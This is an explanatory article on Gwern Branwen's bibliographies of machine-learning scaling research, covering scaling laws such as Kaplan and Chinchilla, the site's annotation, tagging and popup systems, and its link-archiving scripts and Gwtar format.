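# Gwern.net's annotated bibliographies of machine learning and scaling research

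## What the scaling list and the paper directories contain

Gwern.net is the personal website of Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer whose subjects range from technology forecasting to poetry by language models. Besides essays, the site has a large collection of links to research on neural networks, the programs made of many simple adjustable units that underlie systems such as ChatGPT. Branwen compiled one part of the collection by hand, a single page dating from 2021 called *Machine Learning Scaling* (the scaling list). Most of the rest is in tag directories, long pages that software assembles from the subject tags on each link. One of these, the *‘AI scaling’ directory*, has the same subject as the list, which is what happens to a neural network when it is made larger or trained with more data or computing power.

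Branwen is best known in AI for an early argument about that question, made in *The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave his 2024 video interview with Branwen a title that began "Anonymous Writer Who Predicted AI Trajectory". The essay discusses GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just announced. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 117 times as many as its predecessor, and much the same simple design. Branwen had half expected the benefits of size to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, but they did not. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that nobody had built into it.

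Branwen used this to argue for the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple networks become far more general when they are made much larger and trained on enough varied data. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that a network can memorise a few sums, but memorising all the arithmetic on the internet would take more room than learning to add, so training comes to favour real addition. The essay is advocacy as well as analysis, and Branwen is scathing in it about AI researchers who did not see GPT-3 coming.

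### Scaling laws, from Kaplan to 2026

The hypothesis drew much of its force from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its training data or its computing power. The best-known early example comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given plenty of data and training time, the loss L followed the number of parameters N:

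L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13, whose exact value depends on how one splits text into tokens. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a cut of about 5%. The trend held over six orders of magnitude in model size, so researchers could train small models and forecast how a large one would do. At this rate, halving the loss by increasing model size alone takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

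Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of any increase in computing power to make the model larger. With ten times the computing power, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing power.

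They then tested the claim with a model called Chinchilla, after which the result is usually named. Chinchilla had the same computing budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes a network take smaller steps as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run. The loss partway through a long schedule is worse than the loss of a run planned to stop there, and this biased their estimate towards bigger models.

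Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but researchers still argue over it. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) supports growing model size and training data equally, based on both the Chinchilla runs and a later dataset called Farseer. *Skaling* (2026), which also uses Farseer, finds that the best ratio falls as compute budgets grow. At 2 × 10^25 operations, ten times beyond the data, its measured trend gives 20–40 tokens per parameter, while a Chinchilla-type formula gives about 380. The results differ partly because they depend on the formula used to fit the data. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), two ways of describing the same runs agree on the best model size only over a narrow range of budgets.

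The figure of 20 also gives only the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company that expects heavy use of a model may well prefer a smaller one, trained for longer, because it costs less to run. Hardly anyone now disputes the basic claim that a bigger model with more computing power does better, which *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) calls "the foundation of the entire AI industry". It was still a minority view in 2021, when Branwen made the list.

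### The hand-made list

Branwen announced the list on the forum LessWrong on 23 October 2021, posting as gwern (2021), in *My ML Scaling bibliography*. Branwen did so out of irritation, because people were again debating work by Thompson and colleagues and many of them, Branwen thought, had no idea what real research on scaling laws looked like. The list was to be "slightly more organized and compact" than the places where Branwen had previously collected such papers. Its one-line description gives the purpose as "showing smooth scaling of neural net performance", so it was not meant as a neutral survey of machine learning.

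The page opens with general results on image classifiers and large datasets, then moves to a group headed "Key GPT papers", which lists the paper by Kaplan and colleagues near the top and the GPT-3 paper soon after. Work on translation, code and fine-tuning follows, and then a long run of papers on vision, speech recognition and models that combine images with text. This run has no headings within it in the copy of 18 June 2026. Some lines cover narrower topics, such as face recognition or recommendation systems. The last groups are titled "Reinforcement Learning" (systems that learn by trial and reward), "Theory" and "Historical". Papers on the same question often share a line, so a result appears beside its follow-ups.

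Most entries consist of a title, authors and a year. Branwen adds brief, opinionated comments to some of them. The first entry, a 2016 paper on whether image networks need to be deep, has the note "negative result, particularly on scaling—wrong, but why?" For a paper on pruning, the removal of connections from a trained network, Branwen summarizes how performance changes as more connections are removed: large cuts do no harm at first, then performance worsens along a power law, then it levels off with models that are tiny but bad. For a Chinese image generator, Branwen gives the amount of training data and the parameter counts, and calls it a "shockingly fast" replication of OpenAI's work.

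The list grew after its launch, at least for a while. A LessWrong reader asked why it lacked DeepMind's work on agents that learn through open-ended play, and Gwern Branwen answered "Backlogged." The paper is now on the list. In the same thread, Branwen pointed to a new historical example, a 1961 dataset that was on Reddit but was never added to the list.

### Checking one entry: Jones on board games

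The comment on Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) is a good test of Branwen's summaries because it contains many numbers. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Training followed AlphaZero, a method in which a network improves by playing itself and uses a tree search to look ahead through possible moves. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks, rated them by playing them against one another, and anchored the ratings to a program that plays these boards perfectly. All the training took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

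Branwen comments that a player with twice its opponent's computing power wins 66% of games, that ten times the training is equivalent to fifteen times the computation during play, and that scaling is smooth across six orders of magnitude of computing power.

The 66% figure agrees with the paper. Jones found that a tenfold increase in training compute adds 500 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess, and that doubling compute lets the stronger side win about two games in three. That fraction is rounded, since under the standard Elo formula a doubling adds about 150 points, which gives the stronger side about 70% of games. The advantage also applies only on the rising part of the curve, because a network with too little training plays at random even with twice the compute, and one that already plays perfectly cannot improve.

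Jones noticed that the same odds arise in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with two draws beats a player with one two times in three. Jones suggested that Hex networks might also hold a pool of strategies in proportion to their compute, but noted that the match could be a coincidence.

The comment's figures for training and play are also right, but it omits a limit. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training let Jones cut the search during play by a factor of about 15 without loss of strength, until the search was down to a single position.

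The six orders of magnitude are harder to verify. Jones capped training compute at 10^12 operations for the smallest board and 10^17 for the largest, a span of five orders of magnitude. Every run passes through smaller amounts before reaching its cap, so six is plausible.

Branwen's comment gets the numbers right but leaves out the paper's main result. The odd title refers to scaling the problem as well as the model. Jones fitted curves on small boards and used them to predict performance on larger ones, and the predictions improved quickly with each small board added to the fit. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size.

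### The historical group

Jones traces the idea of studying power laws in model size back to at least the 1980s, and credits a 2017 paper by Hestness and colleagues, also on the list, with bringing it to a modern audience. Branwen's historical group covers part of the period between. It starts with a 1987 paper on generalisation in psychology, but focuses on research on large collections of text.

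In 2001 Banko and Brill trained several learning methods to choose between easily confused words, and accuracy kept rising as the training text grew to a billion words. In 2007 Brants and colleagues built language models for translation from up to two trillion tokens. With that much text, a deliberately crude way of estimating how likely rare phrases are worked nearly as well as the sophisticated one. In "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira drew the general lesson that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.

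None of the three is about deep networks. Branwen makes that connection explicitly in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which cites Banko and Brill, and Brants and colleagues, as cases where "the curves cross", meaning that one method leads on small datasets and another overtakes it on large ones. On this reading, GPT-3 was the latest instance of a pattern that language researchers had been seeing for two decades. These earlier results are a reasonable precedent for the claim that more data beats cleverer methods. They offer less support for the stronger claim that scale alone leads to general intelligence, which the text researchers were not testing.

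### The "AI scaling" directory

The directory is a different kind of object: several times larger, sorted by date with the newest links first, and still growing.

| | Scaling list | "AI scaling" directory |
|---|---|---|
| Date of copy | 18 June 2026 | 11 July 2026 |
| Size | 160 links | about 790 links, plus 19 pages by Branwen |
| Dated 2022 or earlier | all but one of some 125 dated works | 507 |
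| Dated 2023–2026 | 1 | 229 |
| Chinchilla | absent | present |

The list has 160 links, but a few go to blog posts, tag directories and Branwen's own pages, so the number of papers is somewhat lower. About 70 of the dated works are from 2021. The list gives a dense and useful picture of the field in the year or so after GPT-3, but it contains almost nothing later. The single late entry is a 2024 paper on fine-tuning.

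The *‘AI scaling’ directory* runs from a 1940 article called "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen" to at least 4 June 2026, the date of a tweet near the top. Most entries are papers, and their subjects extend well beyond language models to whale calls and the light curves of stars. The directory also includes news reports on founders leaving Elon Musk's company xAI, researchers' home pages, blog posts and a meme template. A block of 56 links at the end has no reliable dates. Some of these links are labelled with the current year instead, so Leo Breiman's 2001 paper "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" appears as "Breiman 2026".

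The directory is larger than the list but does not replace it. Jones's paper and the main GPT-3 paper are both missing from the directory. Many such papers are probably missing because they are filed in narrower directories, such as the *'AI economics' directory*, which has its own page of links. A reader who wants everything Branwen has filed on scaling has to go through several pages, and the counts above cover only one of them.

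Chinchilla is the most serious gap in the list. It changed the standard advice on how to balance model size and training data, yet it appears in neither the page's text nor its links. The directory has it, along with a 2024 replication attempt and another 2024 paper on why estimates of the best balance disagree. Timing cannot explain the omission, because the list includes Flamingo and Gato, two DeepMind models from spring 2022 that came out slightly after Chinchilla.

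Branwen knew about the result. In a May 2022 Reddit post, now on the site as *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen predicted from "the new Chinchilla scaling laws" that parameter counts would stop climbing. The same post mentions several days spent tagging old notes. Branwen may have shifted effort from the hand-made page to the tags around that time, though no statement on the site confirms or rules this out. A reader who relies on the list alone will find the advice of Kaplan and colleagues on dividing a compute budget, but not Chinchilla's correction to it.

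### Neighbouring pages

The list borrows one line from another bibliography, "Fully-Connected Neural Nets", which covers networks where every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, without the more specialised wiring of modern language models. These networks interest Branwen as an extreme case of the scaling hypothesis because hardly any design could be simpler. The material is now in a tag directory called "MLP NN", after the networks' technical name, multilayer perceptron.

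For newer work, both the list and the 2020 essay refer readers to MLScaling, a Reddit forum on scaling research. Branwen announced the forum on 30 October 2020, according to GreaterWrong's *Scaling laws* index, so it is a year older than the list.

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* is the closest thing on the site to a scorecard of Branwen's forecasts. Branwen wrote the original post two years after GPT-3, made forecasts for the next two years, and has since added bracketed notes, some as late as 2025, on how they turned out. By Branwen's own account, the worst miss was the forecast that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out six months later. Branwen also expected the largest vision models to resist images altered to fool them, and marks this "not yet proven". Branwen still finds fully connected networks plausible,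 but concedes that they "have remained distinctly inferior" and that nobody uses them in practice.

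## How papers are annotated, tagged and shown in popups

Branwen typed the scaling list by hand, but the tag directories come from a database. Each entry is an annotation with a link's title, author, date and tags, and often an abstract or excerpt. The same annotation appears in a popup, a small window that opens when a reader hovers over the link. Branwen therefore writes or corrects an annotation once, and the change appears on every page that links to the paper.

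### Adding a paper

*Design Of This Website*, Branwen's guide to the site's features, shows as an example how he adds a June 2021 paper from arXiv, the server where most machine-learning research first appears. He types the command "gwt", the paper's address, and two tags, "attention/compression" and "t5".

Branwen has to type only that one line. The program fetches the paper's details and abstract from arXiv and cleans up the formatting. Many abstracts are a single dense block, so it breaks them into paragraphs, with some help from machine learning. It then computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. Finally, it queues the paper for archiving and files it under its two tags.

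The two tags are short for "ai/nn/transformer/attention/compression" and "ai/nn/transformer/t5", where each slash leads to a narrower subject. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models, attention is their central mechanism, and T5 is a transformer from Google. To expand an abbreviation, the program looks for an exact match, then checks a list of known short names, then searches for longer tags that contain the typed text. If nothing fits, it treats the text as a typing error and picks the closest existing tag within four single-character changes.

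An unofficial guide to the site's code, based on the version of 8 February 2026, gives that limit as three on its page about *Config.Tags*. The limit in Branwen's own code is four, so the guide's figure is either wrong or out of date.

### Automatic and handwritten annotations

Gwern.net annotates papers automatically when their source provides machine-readable metadata. For machine learning papers, that source is mostly arXiv. The site also takes abstracts from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which host preprints in biology and medicine, and from Crossref, a registry of journal articles. Branwen has to write many of the other annotations by hand.

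Branwen's *Manual of Style* limits the commentary in one annotation to 1,000 words. Longer commentary can be split into several annotations, each attached to a different part of the same document. In Branwen's example, the abstract of the paper on BigGAN, an image generator, leaves out points on pages 6 and 8 that Branwen might want to highlight, so each of those pages can have its own annotation.

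According to the unofficial guide's page on *LinkMetadata.hs*, the database consists of four files: two for handmade annotations, one for semi-automatic ones and one for fully automatic ones. If a link is in more than one file, the site uses the handmade version. This is plausible because an early version of the site already kept generated and handwritten annotations separate.

*Page Lifecycle*, another page of the guide, gives a total of more than 20,000 annotations. This is plausible because Branwen once gave a similar figure for external links and hosted documents combined, though not every link has a full annotation. The page's examples are less reliable. Its sample annotation for the scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues has a tag with capital letters, but Branwen's code converts tags to lower case. The page also describes the tag directories as using tags from the headers of Branwen's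 essays, but the program that builds the directories reads the annotation database, and the *Manual of Style* lists no tag field for essay headers.

Annotations are not always exact copies of their sources. Branwen silently converts spellings to American English and units to metric, even inside quotations. Citations within abstracts also change to the site's own format. Branwen justifies these changes by saying that the original full text is always available, so readers who need the exact wording can quote from that.

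### Tags and directories

Each tag corresponds to a folder on the site, and each folder has a directory page. A PDF saved in a folder gets that folder's tag automatically, and Branwen can add any number of others. Links to a few websites also get a tag automatically, so every link to The Public Domain Review, an online magazine, is listed in the magazine's own directory. Branwen once tried tagging every link in an essay with the essay's subject, but dropped the rule because it tagged too many links.

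A link cannot have both a tag and a narrower version of it. If Branwen enters "ai" and "ai/nn/transformer/gpt", the program deletes "ai". A directory page therefore lists only links with its exact tag and leaves out those with narrower tags. This rule probably explains why the "AI scaling" directory is missing some papers, such as Jones's. Links to the narrower directories are near the top of each page.

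Those links follow an introduction, if Branwen has written one. Branwen's own pages on the subject come first, then everything else, newest first, with Wikipedia articles and untitled links at the end. The *‘retrieval AI’ directory*, on systems that search for documents, is typical. In June 2026, its first dated entries were papers from that year, and an article on how the newsletter platform Substack chooses posts for its readers appeared a little further down.

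One directory has no subject and shows the latest additions: up to 50 annotated links, 50 links without an abstract or excerpt, and 10 of Branwen's own pages. It is a more convenient way to follow the collection than checking each tag.

The site's code sets a target of fewer than 100 links per tag. The "AI scaling" directory has about 790 and is long overdue for splitting. Branwen describes that job as several hours of tedious work, since someone has to read the whole list, think of sensible subdivisions and move the items one by one.

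### Labels for laboratories

Branwen also records which laboratory a paper comes from by adding a label to the paper's web address. The address of any DeepMind paper, for example, gets "#deepmind" at the end, and the site shows DeepMind's logo beside the link. The link still works because browsers treat the text after "#" as the name of a section to jump to, and open the page as normal if no such section exists.

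By 19 April 2023, Branwen had 51 affiliation labels. Branwen writes that they are especially useful for Chinese AI research, because Chinese groups often put revealing papers on arXiv without publicizing them. The labels also make papers easier to find again when Branwen remembers the laboratory but not the title.

The trick causes trouble with files hosted on Gwern.net. The database may store a PDF's annotation under an address ending in "#google", while the folder contains only the PDF, so a program that starts from the file name cannot find the annotation directly. Branwen planned to move the labels into the annotations' metadata, but the directory code still has a workaround for such files.

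### Similar links and Sort By Magic

Embeddings let the site recommend papers that share no tag. The site compares a paper's embedding with all the others and lists the papers with the nearest embeddings as "similar links". According to the unofficial guide's page on *embed.sh*, the embeddings come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, cut down to 512 numbers per text.

In the comments on *If you're not sure how to sort a list or grid*, a LessWrong post about the method, Branwen says the embedding model receives a paper's abstract along with its tags, the titles of the links in its annotation, and the titles of items that cite it. The paper's embedding therefore reflects how Branwen uses the paper as well as what it is about.

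Recommendations sorted only by closeness to the starting paper tend to look jumbled, because two papers can be equally close to it but unrelated to each other. Branwen's solution, "Sort By Magic", starts with one item, moves to its nearest neighbour, then to that neighbour's nearest unused neighbour, and so on until no items are left. In a directory, it starts with the newest annotation.

To see the difference, suppose seven papers lie along a line at positions 0 to 6, the list starts at 3, and ties go to the lower number.

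| Method | Order | Steps | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start | 3, 2, 4, 1, 5, 0, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 21 |
| Nearest unused neighbour | 3, 2, 1, 0, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 | 9 |

The first list alternates from side to side, with each jump longer than the last. The second moves smoothly except for one jump, from 0 to 4. No route that starts at 3 can be shorter than 9, but this simple method does not guarantee the best route with real embeddings.

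Branwen noticed that such jumps often fall where the topic changes, and uses them to divide the list into groups. As *Hierarchical Embeddings for Text Search* explains, the number of groups is the square root of the number of documents, rounded up, and the cuts go at the largest jumps. A list of 100 papers gets 10 groups, and one the size of the "AI scaling" directory would get nearly 30. A language model then names each group.

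The groups are only a rough guide. In the example above, cutting at the jump would put papers 3 and 4 in different groups even though they are neighbours, because the route happened to start in the other direction. Real topics have clearer gaps between them than the points on an evenly spaced line, but a paper on the border between two topics could easily end up in the wrong group.

Branwen says the method works "surprisingly well", but this is his personal judgement, not a measured result. One LessWrong commenter, Algon, tried it on a list of questions and found that it grouped them by wording, such as those starting with "what is". Branwen replied that the annotations should suffer less from this because they have a uniform format and plenty of information about their subject. His defence is reasonable for papers with an abstract and several tags, but weaker for links with little more than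 a title.

### What is still a proposal

*Design Of This Website* also sets out a plan to make tagging much less work. A classifier trained on the thousands of papers Branwen has already tagged would tag new ones. Branwen thought it could easily find the right tags for over 90% of annotations, and that this was well within the technology of 2023. Software would also propose ways to split a tag that had grown too large. For a new tag, Branwen would pick a few examples, then accept or reject the software's suggestions, and it would learn from each answer.

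By 2026 Branwen had built the sorting part. The directory code adds a "Sort By Magic" section with machine-generated group names to any directory that has enough titled links. It skips the directory of new additions because the subjects there are too mixed to form sensible groups.

Tags still come from Branwen typing them, from the folder a file is in, or from fixed rules about websites. The tagging code has no classifier, and although it sets a target of 100 links per tag, it can't split a tag that exceeds it. Branwen hoped the manual tagging would one day be used to train an automatic replacement, but that hasn't happened yet, so the directories depend on one person's time and attention.

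Branwen has also proposed, but not implemented, search within documents. The "similar" links work on whole items, so a reader cannot select a paragraph and find related passages. *Hierarchical Embeddings for Text Search* suggests computing an embedding for every paragraph, merging similar neighbours into larger blocks, and searching from the largest blocks down to the smallest.

### Seven designs for the popups

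The popups took even longer to get right than the tags. By Branwen's count, the version in use in March 2023 was at least the seventh. The main difficulty was that annotations are most useful when they link to one another, but each extra link makes them harder to fit on a page.

Branwen began in 2009 with bare links and no bibliography software. Branwen cared about getting the reader to the full text, whereas programs such as Zotero focus on formatting citations. But when a bare link stopped working, it could be hard to tell what it had pointed to. Branwen began putting the title and author in a tooltip, the plain text that browsers show when the mouse rests on a link, and later added whole excerpts. Tooltips cannot contain italics or working links, and they do not appear on phones. Branwen also had to copy the text by hand for every link to the same paper.

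Said Achmiz, who has developed much of the site's design and browser code since 2017, added the first real popups in July 2019. They fetched the opening of a Wikipedia article when a reader hovered over a link to it. A Wikipedia editing tool that Branwen had used around 2005 did much the same.

Branwen wanted popups for arXiv papers too, without having to run a database on a server, so the next design copied each annotation into every link to the paper. This made the pages about 10% larger, but readers could not open one popup from inside another. If a paper's popup mentioned a dozen other papers, the reader had to open each one in a new tab.

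To fix this, Branwen copied annotations into the annotations that linked to them. If every annotation linked to ten others, a single link with three levels would carry 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 annotations. Some pages reached 10 MB. Branwen had assumed that this would be no worse than loading a large image, but browsers have to do far more work to process a page's code. The problem was worst on phones, which about half of the site's readers were using by then.

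In December 2020 Branwen replaced the copies with a link bibliography, a list at the end of the page that included each annotation once. Popups loaded annotations from this list. Two papers that cited each other no longer caused trouble, because the popups could go back and forth between the same two entries. Branwen had meant only to save space, but found the list worth reading as an annotated bibliography of the page. Moving it to a separate file made pages fast again, but readers had to wait when they opened the first popup.

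The lasting solution, in January 2021, was to give each annotation its own file. When the reader hovers over a link, the browser fetches only the file for that link. The unofficial guide's page on *annotations.js* matches Branwen's account of this and adds that the browser keeps the annotation for reuse. Because each popup loads only on request, popups can open inside popups without limit.

Branwen tried to store the introductions of Wikipedia articles in the same way, but they link to so many other articles that after about a week the download had reached roughly 100 MB and was far from complete. Achmiz instead wrote a version that fetches Wikipedia articles live, section by section.

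Achmiz also added previews of PDFs, videos and other websites, and let readers move, pin and resize the windows. Achmiz later rewrote the popup code to prepare each popup out of sight, so that it appears complete. Branwen also credits the programmer Shawn Presser for the popup code. Branwen worked mostly on the database and the programs that build the pages.

### Backlinks, and the cost of the design

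The popups also made better backlinks possible. A backlink leads from a paper to the places that cite it. Wikipedia's "What links here" page lists the linking articles but does not show where in each article the link is. Gwern.net opens the citing passage, so a reader can see why Branwen cited the paper.

This works because every link has its own label within a page, usually made from the author and year, such as "smith-2020". Branwen originally introduced the labels so that a later mention of a paper could point back to an earlier discussion on the same page. The labels also let other pages point to the same spot, and backlinks followed in 2021. The text around each backlink loads only when a reader opens it, since a much-cited paper may have scores of backlinks.

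A saved page now contains the main text and its links, but not the annotations, backlinks and similar links, which are in separate files. A full copy of the site would need those files and the code that puts them together. Branwen had wanted a copy that someone could get working a hundred years later "with a little elbow-grease", but gave up that goal. Branwen knew the risk, having seen earlier hypertext systems vanish once their software stopped working, while ordinary papers survived because they had few features that could break.

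## How linked papers and pages are archived

An annotation preserves a paper's title and abstract, but a reader who wants the paper itself needs a link that works. In March 2011 Branwen estimated how many of the site's links would still work in 2070. Gwern.net then had about 6,800 external links, some 2,200 of them to sites other than Wikipedia. Branwen's essay *Archiving URLs* starts from a low estimate of link rot, 3% of links a year. The chance that a link survives all 59 years is then:

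0.97^59 ≈ 0.166

That is about one in six, so roughly 365 of the 2,200 links would remain, with a range of 336 to 394. The essay calls this a 95% interval, but its code computes the 5th and 95th percentiles, which give a 90% interval. The range is probably too narrow anyway, because the formula assumes that links fail independently, whereas they often break in batches when a website closes or changes its addresses.

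Even a 3% annual loss rate looks optimistic, since the bookmarking service Pinboard reported in August 2014 that 17% of its three-year-old links and 25% of its five-year-old links were dead, or about 6% a year. At that rate, only 55 to 75 of the 2,200 links would last until 2070. Branwen also tried a rate of 50%, which leaves none, and decided to plan as if every link would die.

### From repairing links to copying them

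For years Branwen dealt with broken links mainly by repairing them. Once a month a program called linkchecker went through the site and listed the broken links. Branwen then looked for each page's new address, or for a copy in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages. Another program submitted links to the Internet Archive before they broke and saved private copies of nearly everything Branwen read online. After six years those copies came to 55 GB.

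The link checker missed many broken links because it detected only errors that websites reported. Carnegie Mellon University's library once broke the links to its PDFs and redirected visitors to its homepage, and Branwen found out only because a reader complained. The Internet Archive had no copy of some pages and a faulty copy of others. When Branwen copied a defunct website about the book *Climbing Mount Improbable* from the archive, he found that its pages still loaded all their files from the original developer's Amazon account. The pages would have stopped working permanently once the developer closed that account. Some links also broke again after Branwen had fixed them, according to *Design graveyard*, his page on abandoned features.

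Around 2019, while waiting for the Internet Archive's slow website to load, Branwen realized that saving the page while it was still online would have taken half a minute. He argues that copying everything in advance saves work as long as fixing a dead link is more than two or three times as hard as archiving a live one. He is sure it is, though he bases this on his experience with one site.

The threshold depends on how many links die, because every link has to be copied but only dead ones need repair. If half of all links die, the two methods take the same total time when a repair takes twice as long as a copy. If a third die, they take the same time when a repair takes three times as long. At 3% a year, a third of links are dead after 13 years and half after 23. At Pinboard's rate, a third are dead after about 7 years and half after about 12. Copying everything therefore makes sense for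 a site meant to last for decades, but much less sense for a blog that its owner may drop in five years.

The *Changelog* lists the new local archive in February 2020. Branwen expected it to raise the bill for Amazon's S3 storage service, and moved the site off S3 the following month.

### From link to snapshot

When a link is new, the site records the date and waits about 60 days before copying the page, since it may still change in its first weeks. The wait was originally 120 days and then 90, but Branwen shortened it because he kept finding that pages had gone offline or behind a paywall in the meantime.

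The unofficial guide to the site's code describes the opposite rule. According to its page on *LinkArchive.hs*, the program copies only links first seen *less* than 60 days ago. That would defeat the purpose of waiting, and any link not copied within 60 days would never get a snapshot. Either the guide's quotation of the code is wrong or the code has a bug.

Each build of the site makes at most 12 new snapshots, to spread out the work of checking them. According to the guide, PDFs and a few other types of link do not count towards the 12.

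A script, *linkArchive.sh* (Branwen, 2020), then makes the copy. It first computes a hash of the web address, a 40-character string that is always the same for a given address. It uses the hash as the file name and saves the file in a folder named after the website. The hash avoids the awkward symbols in many web addresses and lets the script check quickly whether it already has a copy.

If the link leads to a PDF, the script downloads the file and checks that it is a PDF, because some servers send a web page instead. It then runs text recognition so readers can search scanned pages, and compresses the file, often to a half or a third of its original size. Compression once made an arXiv paper 50 times larger, so the script now uses a tool that guards against this.

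For a web page, the script uses SingleFile, a program that saves a page with its images and styling as one file. SingleFile opens the page in a browser, waits for the images to load, and has 200 seconds to finish. On Substack pages it also removes the page's own code, which can otherwise replace the saved article with an error message a moment after it opens. The script throws away any result that is smaller than 1 KB or contains a phrase such as "404 Not Found" or "Access Denied". This catches many error pages but also rejects genuine articles that include one of those phrases.

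Branwen then compares the snapshot with the original in a browser. If the copy is broken, he makes another by hand or puts the website on a list of sites to skip. He removes advertisements and other clutter, often by adding rules to his ad blocker that also clean up later snapshots. *Archiving URLs* describes this check for both PDFs and web pages, but the script opens only web pages for review.

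Branwen estimates that a review takes 10 to 60 seconds and that there are about ten a day, which adds up to roughly 10 to 60 hours a year. *Design Of This Website* describes the trade-off as "expensive short-term but cheap long-term".

Finally, the program that builds the site points the link to the snapshot and keeps the original address in the page's code. Readers did not always want the local address, particularly when they copied a link to use elsewhere. Since July 2024 the pages have again linked to snapshots by default, but JavaScript in the reader's browser restores the original address when the reader copies or clicks a link. A reader who clicks a dead link could therefore still reach an error page, even though Gwern.net has a copy that the popup would show.

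### Three versions of an arXiv paper

Papers on arXiv, which matter most for the machine-learning collection, needed special treatment. The usual link to an arXiv paper leads to a page with its title, authors and abstract. A snapshot of that page would be nearly useless because the annotation already contains the same information. Linking to the PDF instead would force people on phones to zoom in and scroll sideways to read it.

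Branwen's solution gives the reader three versions from one ordinary link:

- The popup shows the abstract, along with Branwen's tags and any other additions.
- The title in the popup leads to a PDF on Gwern.net.
- A link marked "HTML" leads to a version that adapts to a phone's screen, made by a conversion service called Ar5iv.

The local PDF is often faster to open, since Branwen compresses it and some originals are very large. The paper on OFA, a model that handles both images and text, is 35 MB on arXiv. Hosting the PDFs also spares arXiv, a non-profit with little money, the cost of serving everyone who opens one in a popup. Ar5iv is less dependable because it runs about a month behind, cannot convert some papers and garbles others. If it has no version of a paper, the link falls back to the ordinary arXiv page.

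The archiving script does not download from an address again if it already has a file for it. If a paper's results are later corrected, the PDF on Gwern.net stays the same until Branwen replaces it, so it is safer to check arXiv for a newer version before quoting a number.

### Gwtar and very large pages

SingleFile snapshots can be very large. A normal web page loads many of its images only when the reader scrolls down to them, but a browser has to download a SingleFile snapshot in full. The homepage of PaintsUndo, an AI project that imitates how people draw, has 0.6 MB of HTML, but its snapshot is 485 MB. Even an ordinary blog post can exceed 20 MB.

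The script splits snapshots over 5 MB back into a page and a folder of images. Readers then download only what they need, but Branwen has to manage many more files. He accepts this for the automatic snapshots, which have their own part of the site, but likes it less for pages that he wants search engines to find and other people to copy.

File size became a pressing problem in January 2026, when Branwen was rescuing the lectures of the game designer Brian Moriarty, whose website had gone down. Including the audio recordings of one lecture, "The Secret of Psalm 46", increased its snapshot from under 1 MB to 286 MB. In response, Branwen and Achmiz created a file format that keeps everything in one file but lets a browser download it in pieces. Branwen describes the format in *Gwtar*.

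A Gwtar file starts with a short program and an index of the file's contents. The program triggers the browser's stop command to prevent it from downloading the rest, then requests only the part with the page's text. The images and recordings in that text have deliberately false addresses. When the browser fails to load one, the program looks it up in the index and fetches the right part of the file. Most web servers can already send part of a file, because browsers use the same feature to resume interrupted downloads, so hosting a Gwtar file should require no special software.

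Branwen's Gwtar files can also include spare data for repairing damage. In a test on a 4.9 MB file, he set 32 randomly chosen bytes to zero. This damaged 29 of the file's 1,997 blocks, and a repair program restored the file exactly, using 29 of the 499 spare blocks.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that a Gwtar file does not open properly from a reader's own computer, which is an odd weakness for an archive format. Browsers restrict what a local page can load, so the reader must first unpack the file with a typed command. Branwen considers this the format's biggest drawback, but an acceptable one. Gwern.net also had to work around Cloudflare, the company that delivers its pages, because Cloudflare ignores requests for part of a web page. The site labels Gwtar files as an unknown file type so that Cloudflare lets these requests through.

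### Size, gaps and copyright

Soon after its launch in 2020, the archive covered about 5,300 links and took up 20 GB. By 9 March 2023 it had grown to 14,352 links and 47 GB, including some old snapshots that no page uses any more. It grew by about eight links a day, close to Branwen's figure of ten reviews a day. The unofficial guide, which describes the code as of February 2026, still gives the 2023 total. If the archive kept growing at the same pace, it would have about 25,000 links by the end of 2026.

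The archive deliberately excludes many pages, and according to the guide, the program has more than 800 rules for addresses to skip. Some cover sites that Branwen trusts to last, such as Wikipedia. Others cover things that a snapshot cannot capture, such as videos, interactive tools and pages that require a login. The archive may therefore preserve a machine learning paper but not its online demonstration. Pages that have already gone behind a paywall are also hard to save, and shortening the wait to 60 days has reduced that problem but not solved it.

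Branwen tells search engines not to index the snapshots. He says some owners "might not appreciate the mirrors", and he does not want to keep the snapshots' addresses working forever for outside links. Search engines may index the PDFs he uploads by hand to the tag folders.

Branwen reports only one demand to remove a copy under US copyright law, from a local newspaper. This is weak evidence that owners don't mind, since they would have trouble finding the copies, and it doesn't settle whether the copying is lawful.

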